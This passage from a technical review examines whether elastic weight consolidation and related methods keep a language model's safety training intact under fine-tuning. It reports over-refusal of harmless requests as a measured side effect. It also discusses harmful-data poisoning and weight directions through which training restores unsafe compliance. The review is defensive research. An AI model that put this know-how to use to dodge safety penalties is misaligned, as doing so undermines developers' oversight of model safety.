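If Δ is perpendicular to all 500 gradients, every term is zero. The matrix therefore has rank at most 500, meaning that it penalizes changes in at most 500 independent directions. In a model with 7 billion weights, at least 6,999,999,500 independent directions have no penalty. A change in a random direction would have, on average, only one part in 14 million of its squared length in the directions that the estimate covers.

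Summing exactly over next tokens raises the limit, because each position can then contribute almost as many directions as the vocabulary has tokens. For 500 answers of 50 tokens each, the limit is about 800 million directions, or 11% of the total. The useful number is probably far smaller, since Li and colleagues cite several studies in which a few directions dominate such matrices.

The Fisher matrix for a single refusal logit covers only one direction, so low rank is not in itself a mistake. But other harmful requests may depend on directions that none of the 500 examples covers.

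The diagonal estimate and K-FAC avoid most of these zeros by making assumptions. The diagonal estimate penalizes changes to any weight that has a nonzero gradient in at least one example. K-FAC builds its tables from individual tokens, and 500 answers of 50 tokens provide 25,000 tokens, more than enough to fill a 4,096 × 4,096 table. Both methods therefore penalize changes to many combinations of weights for which the sample provides no evidence.

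Attribution methods also add a small constant to every diagonal entry, which makes the matrix invertible. In a fine-tuning penalty, that constant would penalize moving away from the old weights equally in every direction, and it would be the only protection in directions where the Fisher estimate is zero.

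## Where do estimates of Fisher information go wrong?

The most common estimates of Fisher information give the least protection to the refusals a model has learned best. They are also inaccurate for changes to several weights at once, and contain no information about behaviour outside the data used to compute them. Researchers have measured near-zero Fisher values in a language model, but most of the evidence on the other errors comes from image models, small regression problems or mathematical analysis.

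### Well-learned refusals look unimportant

In the example model that refuses 99% of the time, the empirical estimate was 0.0001 and the true value was 0.0099. For any refusal probability p, a dataset of only refusals gives an estimate of (1 − p)², while the true value is p(1 − p). The estimate is too small by a factor of p/(1 − p), so the error grows as refusal becomes more reliable.

A developer can't correct the empirical Fisher estimates just by raising λ, because they are too small by different factors. Suppose a model refuses one kind of harmful request 99% of the time and another kind 90% of the time, and each refusal depends on its own weight. The true Fisher values are 0.0099 and 0.09, while the empirical estimates are 0.0001 and 0.01. Multiplying both estimates by 9 corrects the value for the 90% refusal but leaves the value for the 99% refusal 11 times too small.

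Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Mitigating the Diminishing Effect of Elastic Weight Consolidation*, found extremely small Fisher values in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it first on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) and then on FEVER (checking a claim against evidence). After the first task, 85.9% of the non-zero Fisher values were below 10⁻¹⁰. The EWC penalty had no effect on forgetting until its weight, λ, reached about 10⁵, and average accuracy was highest at 10⁷. A developer who tried only values of λ up to 10⁴ would have concluded that EWC doesn't work.

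| Training | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Both datasets mixed | 83.9% | 87.8% |
| MNLI, then FEVER, no penalty | 74.9% | 88.2% |
| Same penalty on every weight | 75.9% | 88.0% |
| EWC, λ = 10⁷ | 79.3% | 86.3% |
| Absolute gradients, λ = 1 | 78.7% | 87.2% |

The last row shows one of two remedies that Kruengkrai and Yamagishi propose. It uses absolute values instead of squares for both the gradients and the changes in the weights. This allowed them to use an ordinary λ, but the results were about the same as with EWC. The tiny Fisher values still contained useful information about which weights mattered, since EWC preserved much more of the first task than an equal penalty on every weight did.

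EWC helped much less with another pair of tasks. When the second dataset was VitaminC, a harder fact-checking set, accuracy on MNLI fell to 76.0% without a penalty and 76.5% with EWC. So a suitable λ can compensate for small values, but it doesn't guarantee good protection.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang attribute EWC's poor results to the vanishing values and propose a one-line change to the calculation. Their method, EWC-DR, reverses the sign of every logit before computing the gradients that determine each weight's importance. The answer to which the model originally gave the highest probability then gets a low one, so the gradient for that answer is large. Training on the next task still uses the normal logits.

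In the refusal model, reversing the sign of the logit changes the apparent probability of a refusal from p to 1 − p, so the squared gradient for a refusal changes from (1 − p)² to p².

| Probability of refusal | True Fisher value | Empirical Fisher value | With reversed logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 0.999 | 0.000999 | 0.000001 | 0.998 |

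The result no longer estimates Fisher information. At p = 0.99, it is 99 times the true value, and it rises with confidence while the true value falls. A penalty that uses it would no longer approximate KL divergence.

EWC-DR may still measure something worth protecting. The score for complying is −p, so p² is the squared score of compliance. The true Fisher value includes p² too, but multiplies it by the 1% chance that the model complies. EWC-DR leaves out that multiplication, so it strongly protects any parameter that would receive a large gradient from an example of compliance. This could be useful against poisoned data, although Liu and Chang did not test that.

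The experiments with EWC-DR used image classifiers that learned groups of classes in sequence. On CIFAR-100, final accuracy after ten equal tasks was 10.6% with EWC, 23.4% with Memory Aware Synapses and 29.4% with EWC-DR. The largest improvement was on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the model learned half the classes first and the rest in ten small groups. Final accuracy there rose from 5.8% with EWC to 58.9% with EWC-DR.

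They also trained ViLT, a model that processes images and text together, on four tasks, one after another. Average accuracy at the end was 43.0% with EWC and 52.6% with EWC-DR, although the two methods learned each new task equally well. On NLVR2, which asks whether a statement about a pair of photographs is true, accuracy fell from about 73% to 52.1% with EWC, barely better than guessing, and to 66.5% with EWC-DR. Even with EWC-DR, accuracy on the first task, answering questions about images, fell by half, from 67.7% to 33.6%.

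These gains are large, but they may come partly from the EWC penalty being too weak. A model that remembered only the last of the ten CIFAR-100 tasks could score at most 10%, so EWC at 10.6% was preventing almost no forgetting. Liu and Chang also report importance values for images of one class, summed over the final-layer weights for each of five classes. The five values add up to 0.39 for EWC and 66.9 for EWC-DR, about 170 times as much. The correct class's share of the total differs much less, at 56% with EWC and 62% with EWC-DR, so the reversal mainly made the penalty stronger. Liu and Chang tested a range of λ only for their own method. A fair comparison would also tune λ for EWC, which Kruengkrai and Yamagishi found could matter by several orders of magnitude.

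Another shortcut probably weakened the baseline. Liu and Chang based their experiments on PyCIL, one of the two libraries that van de Ven found to use squared batch gradients. Their code for EWC-DR also uses them.

Reversing the logits can also protect irrelevant weights. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 4 and two wrong classes have logits of −1 and −6. Reversing them gives the last class a probability of 99.3%, so the gradient factor for its weights is 0.993² ≈ 0.99, almost as large as the correct class's. Liu and Chang criticise Memory Aware Synapses for the same kind of protection. The effect is weaker when many wrong classes share the reversed probability. In a language model, it would depend on how that probability is spread across tens of thousands of unlikely tokens, which these experiments did not test.

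### Why the dataset's answers give a biased estimate

Kunstner and colleagues argue more broadly that adding data does not generally bring the empirical Fisher closer to the true Fisher matrix, because the empirical version uses answers from the dataset rather than from the model.

Their simplest example is least-squares regression, where a model f predicts a number and r is its error on one example. The two matrices are

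true Fisher = Σ ∇f ∇fᵀ

empirical Fisher = Σ r² ∇f ∇fᵀ

The empirical Fisher matrix multiplies each example's contribution by its squared error. If the error is 1 on one example and 0.1 on another, the first counts 100 times as much, even if changing the weights would affect both predictions equally. If the model fits every example perfectly, the empirical matrix is zero, while the true Fisher matrix equals the curvature of the loss.

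For the same reason, a few unusual answers can dominate an estimate for refusals. At p = 0.99, a refusal contributes 0.0001 and an example of compliance contributes 0.98, so one mislabelled example among 10,000 would roughly double the estimate. The estimate would be correct if exactly 1% of the answers were compliant, because the dataset would then match the model's behaviour.

The bias can also make a value too large. Suppose the stored refusals begin with "Sorry", but the model gives that word a probability of only 0.1 because it usually begins with "I cannot". The squared score for the word's logit is 0.9² = 0.81, while the true Fisher value is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Weights that affect the wording of a refusal could then receive more protection than weights that determine whether the model refuses. This is a particular risk when the stored refusals were written by people or by another model.

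Kunstner and colleagues argue that the empirical Fisher should be expected to match the true Fisher only when the model can represent the true distribution and has enough data to find it. Defenders of the empirical Fisher often expect the two matrices to agree in a well-trained model because its answers resemble the data. Kunstner and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on 1,000 artificial examples from two groups. The matrices agreed when the groups had the same spread, as logistic regression assumes. When the spreads differed, the matrices could disagree badly even at the best-fitting weights. The model was at least 85% accurate in those cases and only 73% accurate when the matrices agreed, so high accuracy does not show that a Fisher estimate is good.

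### A penalty and an optimiser fail differently

Kunstner and colleagues mainly studied optimisers that divide the gradient by a Fisher matrix to choose better training steps. Dividing by very small values produces very large steps. They tested the empirical Fisher on three small regression and classification problems. It worked well on one and produced poorly sized steps on another. On the third, predicting house prices, its steps sometimes pointed almost opposite to those from the true Fisher.

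EWC does not have that problem because it multiplies by the Fisher values. As long as those values are non-negative, a biased estimate can make the penalty's pull towards the old weights too weak, or strong on the wrong weights, but it cannot reverse the pull. The relevant results for EWC are therefore those on vanishing values and poor agreement at the best-fitting weights. Both kinds of error matter for Garg and colleagues' method because it divides by a Fisher estimate for the new task and multiplies by one for the old tasks. They add a small constant before dividing to keep the steps stable.

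Kunstner and colleagues suggest another reason why the empirical Fisher may help optimisers. It contains information about how much gradients vary between examples, which an optimiser can use to take smaller steps where the gradient is noisy. If so, its success in training isn't evidence that it identifies the weights an old task needs.

The bias has had only a modest effect in tests of EWC on images. Zheng and colleagues compared the empirical version with an exact calculation on 500 examples, choosing the best λ for each. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 87.9% with the empirical version and 88.3% with the exact one. That difference is smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the empirical version, which was about 0.6 points. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) uses an even cruder substitute, the running average of squared gradients that Adam, a standard optimiser, already keeps during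 training. This substitute performed similarly to a separately computed Fisher estimate across EWC and other uses, such as merging models.

Those results may understate the problem for refusals. Accuracy on image classes weights every class equally, but a safety developer cares about a few very reliable answers, and the bias is greatest for those.

Sampling answers from the model removes the bias, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that some programs use the model's most likely answer instead, which makes the estimate less noisy. If a model refuses 99% of the time, its most likely answer is always a refusal, so the estimate is again 0.0001. Setting a language model's temperature to zero when generating answers would cause the same error.

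### Weights that act together

A diagonal estimate can be wrong even if every number in it is exact, because it ignores how weights interact. Suppose two weights have the Fisher matrix

F = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

The penalty for a change Δ is ½ΔᵀFΔ. Raising both weights by 1 gives a penalty of ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9, because their effects reinforce each other. If one weight rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, their effects nearly cancel, and the penalty is ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1. The diagonal estimate gives 1.0 in both cases.

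A larger λ does not solve this. The developer would have to multiply λ by 1.9 to get the correct penalty of 1.9 when both weights rise. The penalty for the nearly harmless change would then also be 1.9, which is 19 times the correct value and would discourage fine-tuning changes that are safe.

The error can be much larger with more weights. If n weights each have a Fisher value of 1 and every pair has an off-diagonal entry of c, moving them all by the same amount gives a penalty under the full Fisher matrix that is 1 + (n − 1)c times the diagonal estimate. With 1,000 weights and c = 0.01, the full penalty is about 11 times the estimate. Small pairwise interactions can therefore add up to a large error when training moves many weights in a coordinated way.

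One alternative is to keep a single direction of the matrix, including all the interactions along it, and ignore the rest. In the two-weight example, this would give a penalty of 1.9 for the first change and zero for the second, much closer to the true values than the diagonal estimate. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) uses such an estimate in EWC for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. This estimate would suit a language model only if a single direction accounted for most of the effect on its refusals, but different kinds of harmful request may well depend on different directions.

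### The diagonal depends on the coordinates

The same two weights can be described by different numbers, for example

u = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and v = (w₁ − w₂)/√2

In these coordinates, the Fisher matrix is [[1.9, 0], [0, 0.1]]. Raising both original weights by 1 changes only u, by √2, and gives a penalty of ½ × 1.9 × 2 = 1.9. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 changes only v and gives a penalty of 0.1. The diagonal estimate is now exact, even though the model and the weight changes are the same as before.

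The full cost does not depend on this choice. Suppose new coordinates are Jθ, where J is any invertible matrix. A change Δ becomes JΔ, and by the chain rule the Fisher matrix becomes J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹. The cost is then

½(JΔ)ᵀ(J⁻ᵀFJ⁻¹)(JΔ) = ½ΔᵀFΔ

Garg and colleagues prove the same for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, as long as the step is very small. Their method uses a diagonal estimate, though, so it lacks this property. A diagonal estimate gives the same result if each weight is only rescaled, but generally a different one if the new coordinates mix weights.

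This matters because a model's behaviour does not determine the coordinates in which its weights are stored. In a language model's attention layers, for instance, one can rotate the output of one matrix and undo the rotation in the next. The model gives exactly the same answers, but EWC with a diagonal estimate may protect it differently. Methods that change coordinates before freezing weights or computing a diagonal try to find coordinates in which the interactions are small.

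Using the dataset's answers and keeping only the diagonal cause separate errors. Martens notes that the full empirical Fisher is still largely independent of the choice of coordinates, even though it is a poorer measure of curvature. So changing coordinates cannot correct the bias from using the dataset's answers, and sampling answers from the model cannot restore the interactions between parameters that the diagonal leaves out.

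### LoRA factors that start at zero

The earlier single-weight example gave LoRA's factor A a Fisher value of zero at the start of training, because B starts at zero. The same happens with whole matrices. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the gradients for the two factors are

gradient for B = GAᵀ

gradient for A = BᵀG

While B is zero, the gradient for A is zero on every prompt, so a Fisher estimate computed then assigns no importance to any entry of A, however strongly the full matrix affects refusals. Using more data, sampling answers, or storing the full Fisher matrix for the two factors would not change this.

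The values for B can miss the important directions too. Suppose a matrix has one row and two weights, and refusals depend only on the second weight. Then the gradient for the weights is G = (0, g). If A starts at (1, 0) and B at 0, the gradient for B is 0 × 1 + g × 0 = 0 and the gradient for A is also zero, so every Fisher estimate is zero. Fine-tuning can then move A to (1, 1) and B to 1, which raises the second weight by 1 without any penalty. A Fisher matrix for the original weights would have given the same change a penalty of ½g².

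In a real model, A starts with random values, so the gradient for B is rarely exactly zero. But B initially receives input only along the directions in A, which for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8 is eight directions out of 4,096. Training then changes A, so B receives input along other directions that the stored estimate doesn't cover.

The zero gradients follow from the algebra, so they occur in language models as well as image models. Their effect on EWC depends on when the developer computes the estimate. Zheng and colleagues compute theirs after training on a task, when both factors have moved away from zero. This may partly explain why separate penalties on the factors worked fairly well in their image experiments. The zero gradients would be a bigger problem for a company that attaches new LoRA factors to a safety-trained model and estimates their Fisher information before fine-tuning.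 Penalising the product BA, as EWC-LoRA does, avoids the problem.

### Behaviour missing from the data

A Fisher estimate can protect only behaviour that its prompts bring out. Suppose a model's refusals of direct requests depend on one weight and its refusals of disguised requests depend on another. A developer who computes F on a few hundred direct requests gets

F = [[0.0099, 0], [0, 0]]

Fine-tuning could lower the second weight by 4.6 with no penalty, which would reduce refusals of disguised requests from 99% to 50%. The estimate here is exact for the prompts the developer used, so a better method of calculation would not raise the penalty.

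The model's answers to harmless requests need protection too. If the Fisher information is estimated only from harmful requests, the penalty may do little to stop the model from starting to refuse innocent questions, such as how to kill a computer process. Including harmless requests that sound dangerous, as Alssum and colleagues did in their safety data, would cover some of this behaviour. It would not cover other behaviours a developer might care about, such as continuing to refuse a harmful request after several turns of persuasion.

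Li, Su and colleagues found indirect evidence of this problem in language models. They identified different important weights in Llama-2-7B-Chat when they used different sets of harmful requests, although they used importance scores related to Fisher values rather than a Fisher penalty. Kruengkrai and Yamagishi varied the number of MNLI examples used for their estimate from about 380 to 38,000 and saw no significant change in performance. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough for one fairly uniform task, but adding more examples of the same kind would not extend protection to a different task.

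The choice of data also depends on what a developer wants to preserve. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) computes its Fisher values on general text like the model's pretraining data, to preserve what the model learned from it. The same estimate would protect refusals poorly, because general text contains few harmful requests to an assistant and even fewer refusals.

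## Does elastic weight consolidation keep a fine-tuned model safe?

In published tests on language models, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) has only partly preserved safety training. On some tasks it barely lowered the attack success rate. On others it lowered the rate a lot, but the model learned much less of the new task. In the most direct comparison, replaying safety examples or matching the old model's outputs worked better than EWC, though EWC may have performed below its best.

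### What Alssum and colleagues compared

Alssum and colleagues ran that comparison in December 2025. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B on their 10,000 examples and then fine-tuned it with LoRA at rank 8 for three epochs. The new task was 5,000 school mathematics problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to classify by sentiment, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. Llama Guard 3 classified the answers to three sets of harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the average over the three sets.

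EWC's main rivals were one method that uses no stored safety examples and two that do.

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) is a form of distillation. It keeps a frozen copy of the safety-trained model as a teacher, runs the customer's examples through both models, and penalises any difference between their predictions. In its usual form the objective is

loss = L_task + λ × KL(teacher ‖ new model)

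When a customer uploads mathematics problems, the teacher supplies answers only to mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model keeps its refusals indirectly, because a model that keeps its old predictions on one kind of prompt tends to keep them on others.

Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores some safety examples together with the logits that the safety-trained model produced for them. During fine-tuning it penalises the squared distance between the stored and current logits:

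loss = L_task + α × average of ‖z_stored − z_now‖²

If fine-tuning lowers the logit by 2.6 in the model with one refusal logit, DER's penalty is 6.76α whatever the logit was before. EWC's penalty, computed with the true Fisher value, is about 25 times smaller if the model used to refuse 99% of the time than if it used to refuse half the time. DER therefore avoids one of EWC's main problems, which is that its penalty is weaker for well-learned refusals.

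Averaged Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) also stores safety examples, but it changes the training steps instead of the loss. At each step it computes the gradient g on the customer's data and the gradient s on a sample of safety examples. If g·s is positive or zero, a step along the task gradient shouldn't raise the safety loss, and A-GEM leaves it alone. If g·s is negative, A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

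g′ = g − [(g·s) / (s·s)] s

For example, if g = (2, −1) and s = (0, 1), the corrected gradient is (2, 0). The model still learns through the first weight, and the second does not change in that step.

The researchers also tried Refresh Learning, a replay method that makes the model briefly unlearn before it learns again, and MagMax, which merges weight changes from different training stages by keeping the largest. Methods that used safety data during fine-tuning had 250 safety examples for mathematics and sentiment and 500 for code, in each case 5% of the size of the customer's dataset.

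### Results on benign data

The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) and the task score for each of the three tasks.

| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Sentiment ASR | Sentiment score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
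| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |

EWC failed in opposite ways on mathematics and code. On mathematics, it cut the attack success rate by only about a third, and the model still complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. The task score fell by one percentage point, or five of the 500 test problems, which is well within chance. On code, EWC cut the attack success rate by four-fifths, but the model solved 14 of the 164 test exercises instead of 34, a drop too large to be chance.

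Sentiment classification was the easy case, since even ordinary fine-tuning left an attack success rate of only 6.2%. Every other method brought it to 2.2% or below. EWC matched A-GEM on safety but was about three percentage points less accurate.

The comparison doesn't include the safety-trained model's scores before fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell how much EWC let the model learn about programming. Its score of 8.5% could be close to where it started. The differences in mathematics scores between the other methods are also weak evidence that one method is better than another. DER's 22.0% and ordinary fine-tuning's 24.8% are 14 problems apart, roughly one standard error of the difference.

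### When a tenth of the data is harmful

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of each customer's dataset with harmful requests and compliant answers. They kept only the methods that had combined low attack success with good task scores in the first test, which excluded EWC, and added three defences designed for safety. SafeInstr is plain replay, which mixes safety examples into the customer's data. SafeLoRA projects the fine-tuning update using the difference between an aligned model and its base version, much as AsFT uses that difference in its penalty. *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) alternates between training on safety examples and on the customer's data, with a penalty that limits how far the weights drift in each phase.

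| Method | Maths ASR | Maths score | Sentiment ASR | Sentiment score | Code ASR | Code score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7% | 22.4% | 78.3% | 94.5% | 86.9% | 20.1% |
| SafeInstr | 5.8% | 21.4% | 6.4% | 94.7% | 7.2% | 19.5% |
| SafeLoRA | 24.4% | 23.0% | 72.4% | 94.7% | 35.5% | 18.3% |
| Lisa | 1.8% | 20.0% | 6.6% | 95.1% | 1.2% | 17.1% |
| DER | 2.3% | 20.8% | 5.9% | 94.3% | 1.7% | 19.5% |
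| A-GEM | 16.6% | 20.6% | 15.0% | 94.6% | 6.8% | 17.7% |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.3% |

Plain replay did surprisingly well for such a simple method, and DER improved on it for all three tasks. A-GEM did much worse than it had on benign data. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between the harmful examples and the safety examples. That is plausible because A-GEM can cancel the part of a step that would raise the loss on the safety examples it has just sampled, but it has no term that restores safety the model has already lost.

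LwF performs very well until the share of harmful data rises. On mathematics with 20% harmful data, the attack success rate with LwF jumped to 55.6%, and at 30% it was 59.9%. The rates were only 3.5% and 4.8% with DER, and 3.9% and 7.1% with Lisa. Alssum and colleagues attribute LwF's failure to distillation being difficult when the training data are very unlike what the teacher learned from.

That explains why harmful data would hurt LwF, but not why the damage should appear so suddenly. Suppose the teacher refuses a request with probability 0.99 and the customer's example shows compliance. In the one-choice model of refusal, the loss on this example is lowest when the new model refuses with probability

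0.99 × λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, this is 49.5%. The formula does not include the share of harmful examples in the dataset, so a model that fitted every example fully would reach the same compromise whether that share was 10% or 20%. The share can matter for a real model, which generalises between examples and stops training before it fits them all, but a jump from 2.7% to 55.6% is still odd.

The 10% figures may also contain a mistake. LwF's attack success rates on all three tasks, and its task scores on two of them, are identical with poisoned and benign data. Five matches between separate training runs are unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of numbers may have been copied into the wrong table. However, in what appear to be further runs with 10% harmful data, LwF held attack success to 12.5% on Mistral-7B and 11.1% on Gemma-2B, against about 80% for ordinary fine-tuning. So LwF probably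 does help at that level, though less than the main table suggests.

DER's weakness was over-refusal. With 10% harmful data, it refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests after training on mathematics, 8.9% after sentiment and 16.1% after code. LwF refused between 1.4% and 3.0%, and Lisa up to 23.5%. Alssum and colleagues suspect that the extra safety data make DER and Lisa oversensitive. But without the over-refusal rate before fine-tuning, we can't tell whether DER made the model more cautious or preserved the caution it already had.

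Using fewer safety examples barely weakened DER. With 50 examples instead of 250, attack success on mathematics rose from 2.3% to 3.5%.

### EWC with poisoned data

An earlier paper did test EWC on poisoned data. In *Vaccine*, Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) used EWC as one of the baselines for their own method, which aims to make safety training more durable by disturbing the model's internal activations while it learns to refuse. They safety-trained Llama-2-7B with LoRA, merged the result into the weights and trained a new LoRA addition on data that included harmful examples. Their harmful score is an attack success rate, measured as the percentage of 500 test requests that receive an unsafe answer, as judged by a moderation model.

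| Fine-tuning task | Harmful score, ordinary | Harmful score, EWC | Task score, ordinary | Task score, EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.8% | 50.6% | 94.8% | 87.4% |
| News topics | 52.6% | 49.8% | 89.2% | 66.8% |
| School mathematics | 68.4% | 51.4% | 23.4% | 5.8% |
| General instructions | 67.8% | 55.6% | 43.1% | 27.9% |

EWC lowered the harmful score on every task, but it cut the mathematics score by three-quarters. The models were not very safe to begin with. Even after ordinary fine-tuning on clean sentiment data, 48.6% of answers were unsafe, so these experiments provide little evidence about a model that refuses reliably.

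After fine-tuning on sentiment with EWC, the model gave exactly 253 unsafe answers out of 500 (50.6%) in nine different settings. Five used 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% harmful data, and four used other dataset sizes. Ordinary fine-tuning produced between 48.6% and 61.4% unsafe answers over the same settings. Even a harmless change to the weights would normally alter a few answers, so the model's behaviour on harmful requests must have hardly changed. The penalty was apparently strong enough to nearly freeze it. Accuracy on sentiment still fell from 88.6% to 80.6% as the share of harmful data rose.

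Huang, Hu and Liu also varied λ, this time on a model that had received their own form of safety training, with 10% harmful data.

| Setting | Sentiment, harmful score | Sentiment accuracy | Maths, harmful score | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 43.8% | 17.6% | 43.8% | 2.2% |
| No EWC | 48.2% | 93.8% | 69.4% | 20.2% |
| λ = 10⁶ | 48.8% | 93.6% | 69.8% | 21.2% |
| λ = 10⁹ | 44.6% | 92.2% | 70.0% | 19.4% |
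| λ = 10¹² | 43.0% | 54.4% | 42.8% | 6.2% |

On sentiment, λ = 10⁹ looks like a good choice. It prevented most of the increase in harmful answers and reduced accuracy by only 1.6 points. But the increase was only 22 answers out of 500, so some of the apparent benefit may be noise. News classification followed the same pattern, with the harmful score falling from 47.8% to 44.8% and accuracy from 89.2% to 88.0%.

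On mathematics, the same λ had no effect. At λ = 10¹² the harmful score returned to its starting level, but the model gained only four points of accuracy instead of 18. The mathematics runs had five times as many harmful examples as the sentiment runs and, judging by the training settings, over ten times as many steps, so training pulled on the protected weights for much longer. A useful λ might lie between 10⁹ and 10¹², but the researchers tested no values in that range.

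### Was EWC given a fair chance?

The experiments by Alssum and colleagues are probably not a full test of whether elastic weight consolidation (EWC) keeps a fine-tuned model safe. They kept their training settings fixed across tasks and models, and they list the LoRA rank, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, but not λ (the strength of the penalty) or how they calculated F (the Fisher information). If they used one λ throughout, one would expect results like theirs, with a penalty too weak for mathematics and too strong for code. On mathematics, where EWC barely reduced accuracy, a larger λ might well have preserved more safety.

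Tuning λ alone probably could not have closed EWC's gap with DER on code. A lower λ would let the model learn more but should also push the attack success rate above 8.7%, while raising λ should reduce both learning and attack success. DER did better on both measures, with an attack success rate of 0.5% and more than twice the code score, so EWC would have needed a better F as well as a better λ.

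The estimate of F may well have been poor. Both groups fine-tuned with LoRA, which is a problem if the software calculates Fisher values for the two factors separately. The problem could be worst in *Vaccine*, which attaches new factors after safety training. Fisher values calculated for those factors before fine-tuning would suffer from the zero gradients described earlier. The size of λ also hints that the Fisher values were very small. The penalty had no visible effect in *Vaccine* at λ = 10⁶, and Kruengkrai and Yamagishi similarly found no effect with BERT below about 10⁵.

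Another complaint is that replay has an unfair advantage, since DER and A-GEM see safety examples throughout fine-tuning and EWC sees only stored Fisher values. This is true, but LwF doesn't use safety examples during fine-tuning either, and on mathematics with benign data it cut attack success to 2.7% where EWC managed 44.8%. Access to safety data cannot explain that difference. (The doubt about LwF's duplicated figures applies here too, since it is not clear which set is correct.)

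There are also probably few developers who could use EWC but not replay. Calculating F requires harmful prompts and a safety-trained model, and anyone with those can have the model answer the prompts and store the refusals, which is all that replay requires. The exception is a developer who receives the Fisher values without the data behind them. In ordinary continual learning, old data may be private or too large to keep, but safety examples are often public and replay requires few of them. At four bytes per number, the full logits for 250 answers of 100 tokens would take 3.2 GB, compared with about 28 GB for a Fisher diagonal covering all of Llama-2-7B. Stored as text, the same answers would take well under a megabyte.

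Huang, Hu and Liu raise a different objection, that any defence acting during fine-tuning, including replay and EWC, adds computation to every customer's job. The added computation seems a minor issue for EWC, whose memory use is the larger burden. The provider calculates F once for each safety-trained model and can reuse it for every customer, and the penalty needs only a few operations per weight.

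More recent results on benign data are similarly mixed. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an attack success rate of 4.5% before fine-tuning. Ordinary training on medical data raised the rate to 14%, while training with EWC raised it to 9.5%, preventing about half of the damage. EWC gave almost no protection on financial data, where the rate rose to 81% with ordinary training and 78.5% with EWC. *SafeAnchor* (2026) considers models fine-tuned on several domains in turn, where losses of safety can add up.

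In these results, the useful penalty strength λ appears to depend heavily on the task. That is awkward for a provider, who doesn't know in advance what a customer will upload and would have to pay for a new search for λ with every job.

### Other routes through the weights

In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue that defences that restrict the weights fail however they are tuned, because a large model has so many redundant weights that training can restore harmful behaviour by another route. They name EWC as an example but did not run it. Their experiments instead use Lisa to represent methods that limit how far the weights move.

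Lu and colleagues found that, with 10% harmful data, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 70.7% of harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.5% with Lisa, averaged over four tasks. Alssum and colleagues had measured between 1.2% and 6.6% for Lisa with the same share of harmful data. The two groups used different models, judges and training settings, and Lu and colleagues took Lisa's hyperparameters from its original paper. Since results for the same defence can differ this much between laboratories, any single EWC baseline should be interpreted cautiously.

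The clearest evidence for the redundancy argument is a stress test in which Lu and colleagues trained the same model only on harmful data, with a penalty on the distance between its weights and those of the safe model. Between step 60 and step 600, the harmful score rose from 8% to 73%, while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on a harmless task moved the weights by more than 2, so the model became harmful at a shorter distance than benign training normally covers.

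This experiment shows convincingly that distance from the old weights is a poor measure of safety, but it doesn't test EWC, because its penalty treats every weight alike. In the earlier example with Fisher values of 9 and 1, the EWC penalty is 3.6 for moving the first weight by 0.9 and 0.4 for moving the second by the same amount. A weight change could therefore become nine times as damaging without getting longer, and the EWC penalty would rise while the uniform penalty stayed the same. Testing EWC would require repeating the experiment and tracking ΔᵀFΔ as well as distance. If the harmful score rose while ΔᵀFΔ stayed flat, training would have made the model less safe in a way that the Fisher estimate misses.

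Lu and colleagues also confined harmful training to randomly chosen, nearly perpendicular sets of weight changes. The training restored harmful behaviour in all eight trials, which counts against any defence that blocks a short list of harmful directions. However, each set was still large, with about 1.4 million numbers free to change if they adapted all the linear layers, as in their main experiments. They also prove that a random set almost always contains some change that lowers the harmful loss. As they acknowledge, the proof guarantees only a first small step, and the evidence that training can go on to restore harmful behaviour comes from the eight trials.

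A diagonal EWC penalty would still restrict movement in such random directions. Each one includes a little of every weight, so the size of the penalty depends on the average Fisher value. The greater danger is a non-random direction that mainly changes weights with Fisher values close to zero, because the penalty would barely restrict it. There could be many of these directions, since the great majority of Fisher values in BERT were tiny.

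Lu and colleagues' own defence leaves the weights alone and fixes the last internal state before the model chooses a token. Before fine-tuning, they record this state h_ref at the end of a few harmful prompts, called anchors. During fine-tuning they add

λ × average over anchors of ‖h_now − h_ref‖²

to the loss. With eight anchors, the average harmful score was 5.7%, and task performance matched ordinary fine-tuning at about 78%. One anchor was enough to bring the score on sentiment data from 67.8% to about 6%.

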